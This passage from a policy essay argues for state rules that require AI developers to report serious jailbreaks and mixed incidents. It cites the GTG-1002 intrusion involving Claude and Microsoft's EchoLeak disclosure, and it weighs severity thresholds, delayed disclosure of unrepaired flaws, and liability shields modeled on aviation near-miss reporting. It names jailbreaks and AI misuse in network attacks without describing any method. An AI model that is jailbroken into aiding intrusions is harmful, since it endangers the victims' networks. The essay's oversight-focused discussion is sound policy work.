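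In a mixed incident, the victim and the developer each have information the other lacks. GTG-1002's victims could have noticed an intruder in their networks but had no way to know that Claude was involved, while Anthropic could see Claude's part but not everything that happened afterwards. An agency that received reports from both could match them.

The usual objection to requiring reports of jailbreaks is that people jailbreak chatbots constantly, and if developers had to report every case, the agency would be overwhelmed by trivial ones. The legislators behind SB 53 also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. The burden is a strong argument against requiring reports of every jailbreak, but not against requiring reports of the worst ones. New York's requirement of demonstrable evidence of increased risk would have filtered out most jailbreaks. A state could also use a severity scale,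 such as the one Anthropic has drafted with other companies, and ask for reports only above a certain score.

A second worry is that a report may describe a flaw the developer has not yet repaired. California's legislators gave a similar reason for secrecy, writing that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A collection of unrepaired flaws would attract spies. The state could reduce this danger by first asking only for the product, date and severity, then asking for the method of attack after the developer repairs the flaw. Permanent secrecy is harder to justify, because other developers may have the same flaw and can't fix it unless they know about it. Microsoft published its record of EchoLeak after repairing the flaw, which allowed security teams at other companies to learn from it.

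Liability is the most difficult objection. The three state laws keep incident reports out of public-records requests, but they do not bar anyone from using the reports against the developer in court. A company that investigates a near miss thoroughly may create evidence for the FTC or a future plaintiff, so its lawyers may advise it to investigate less. The company might also describe the event as an attack and leave out its own mistake.

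American pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. Accidents and crimes get no such protection. A rule for AI partly modeled on this could protect a developer's report of a jailbreak that hurt nobody, while leaving the developer fully liable if the same jailbreak later did harm. Victims would lose some evidence if a court could not see the earlier report, so the protection should cover only the report. Courts could still use the underlying logs to establish what the developer knew and when.
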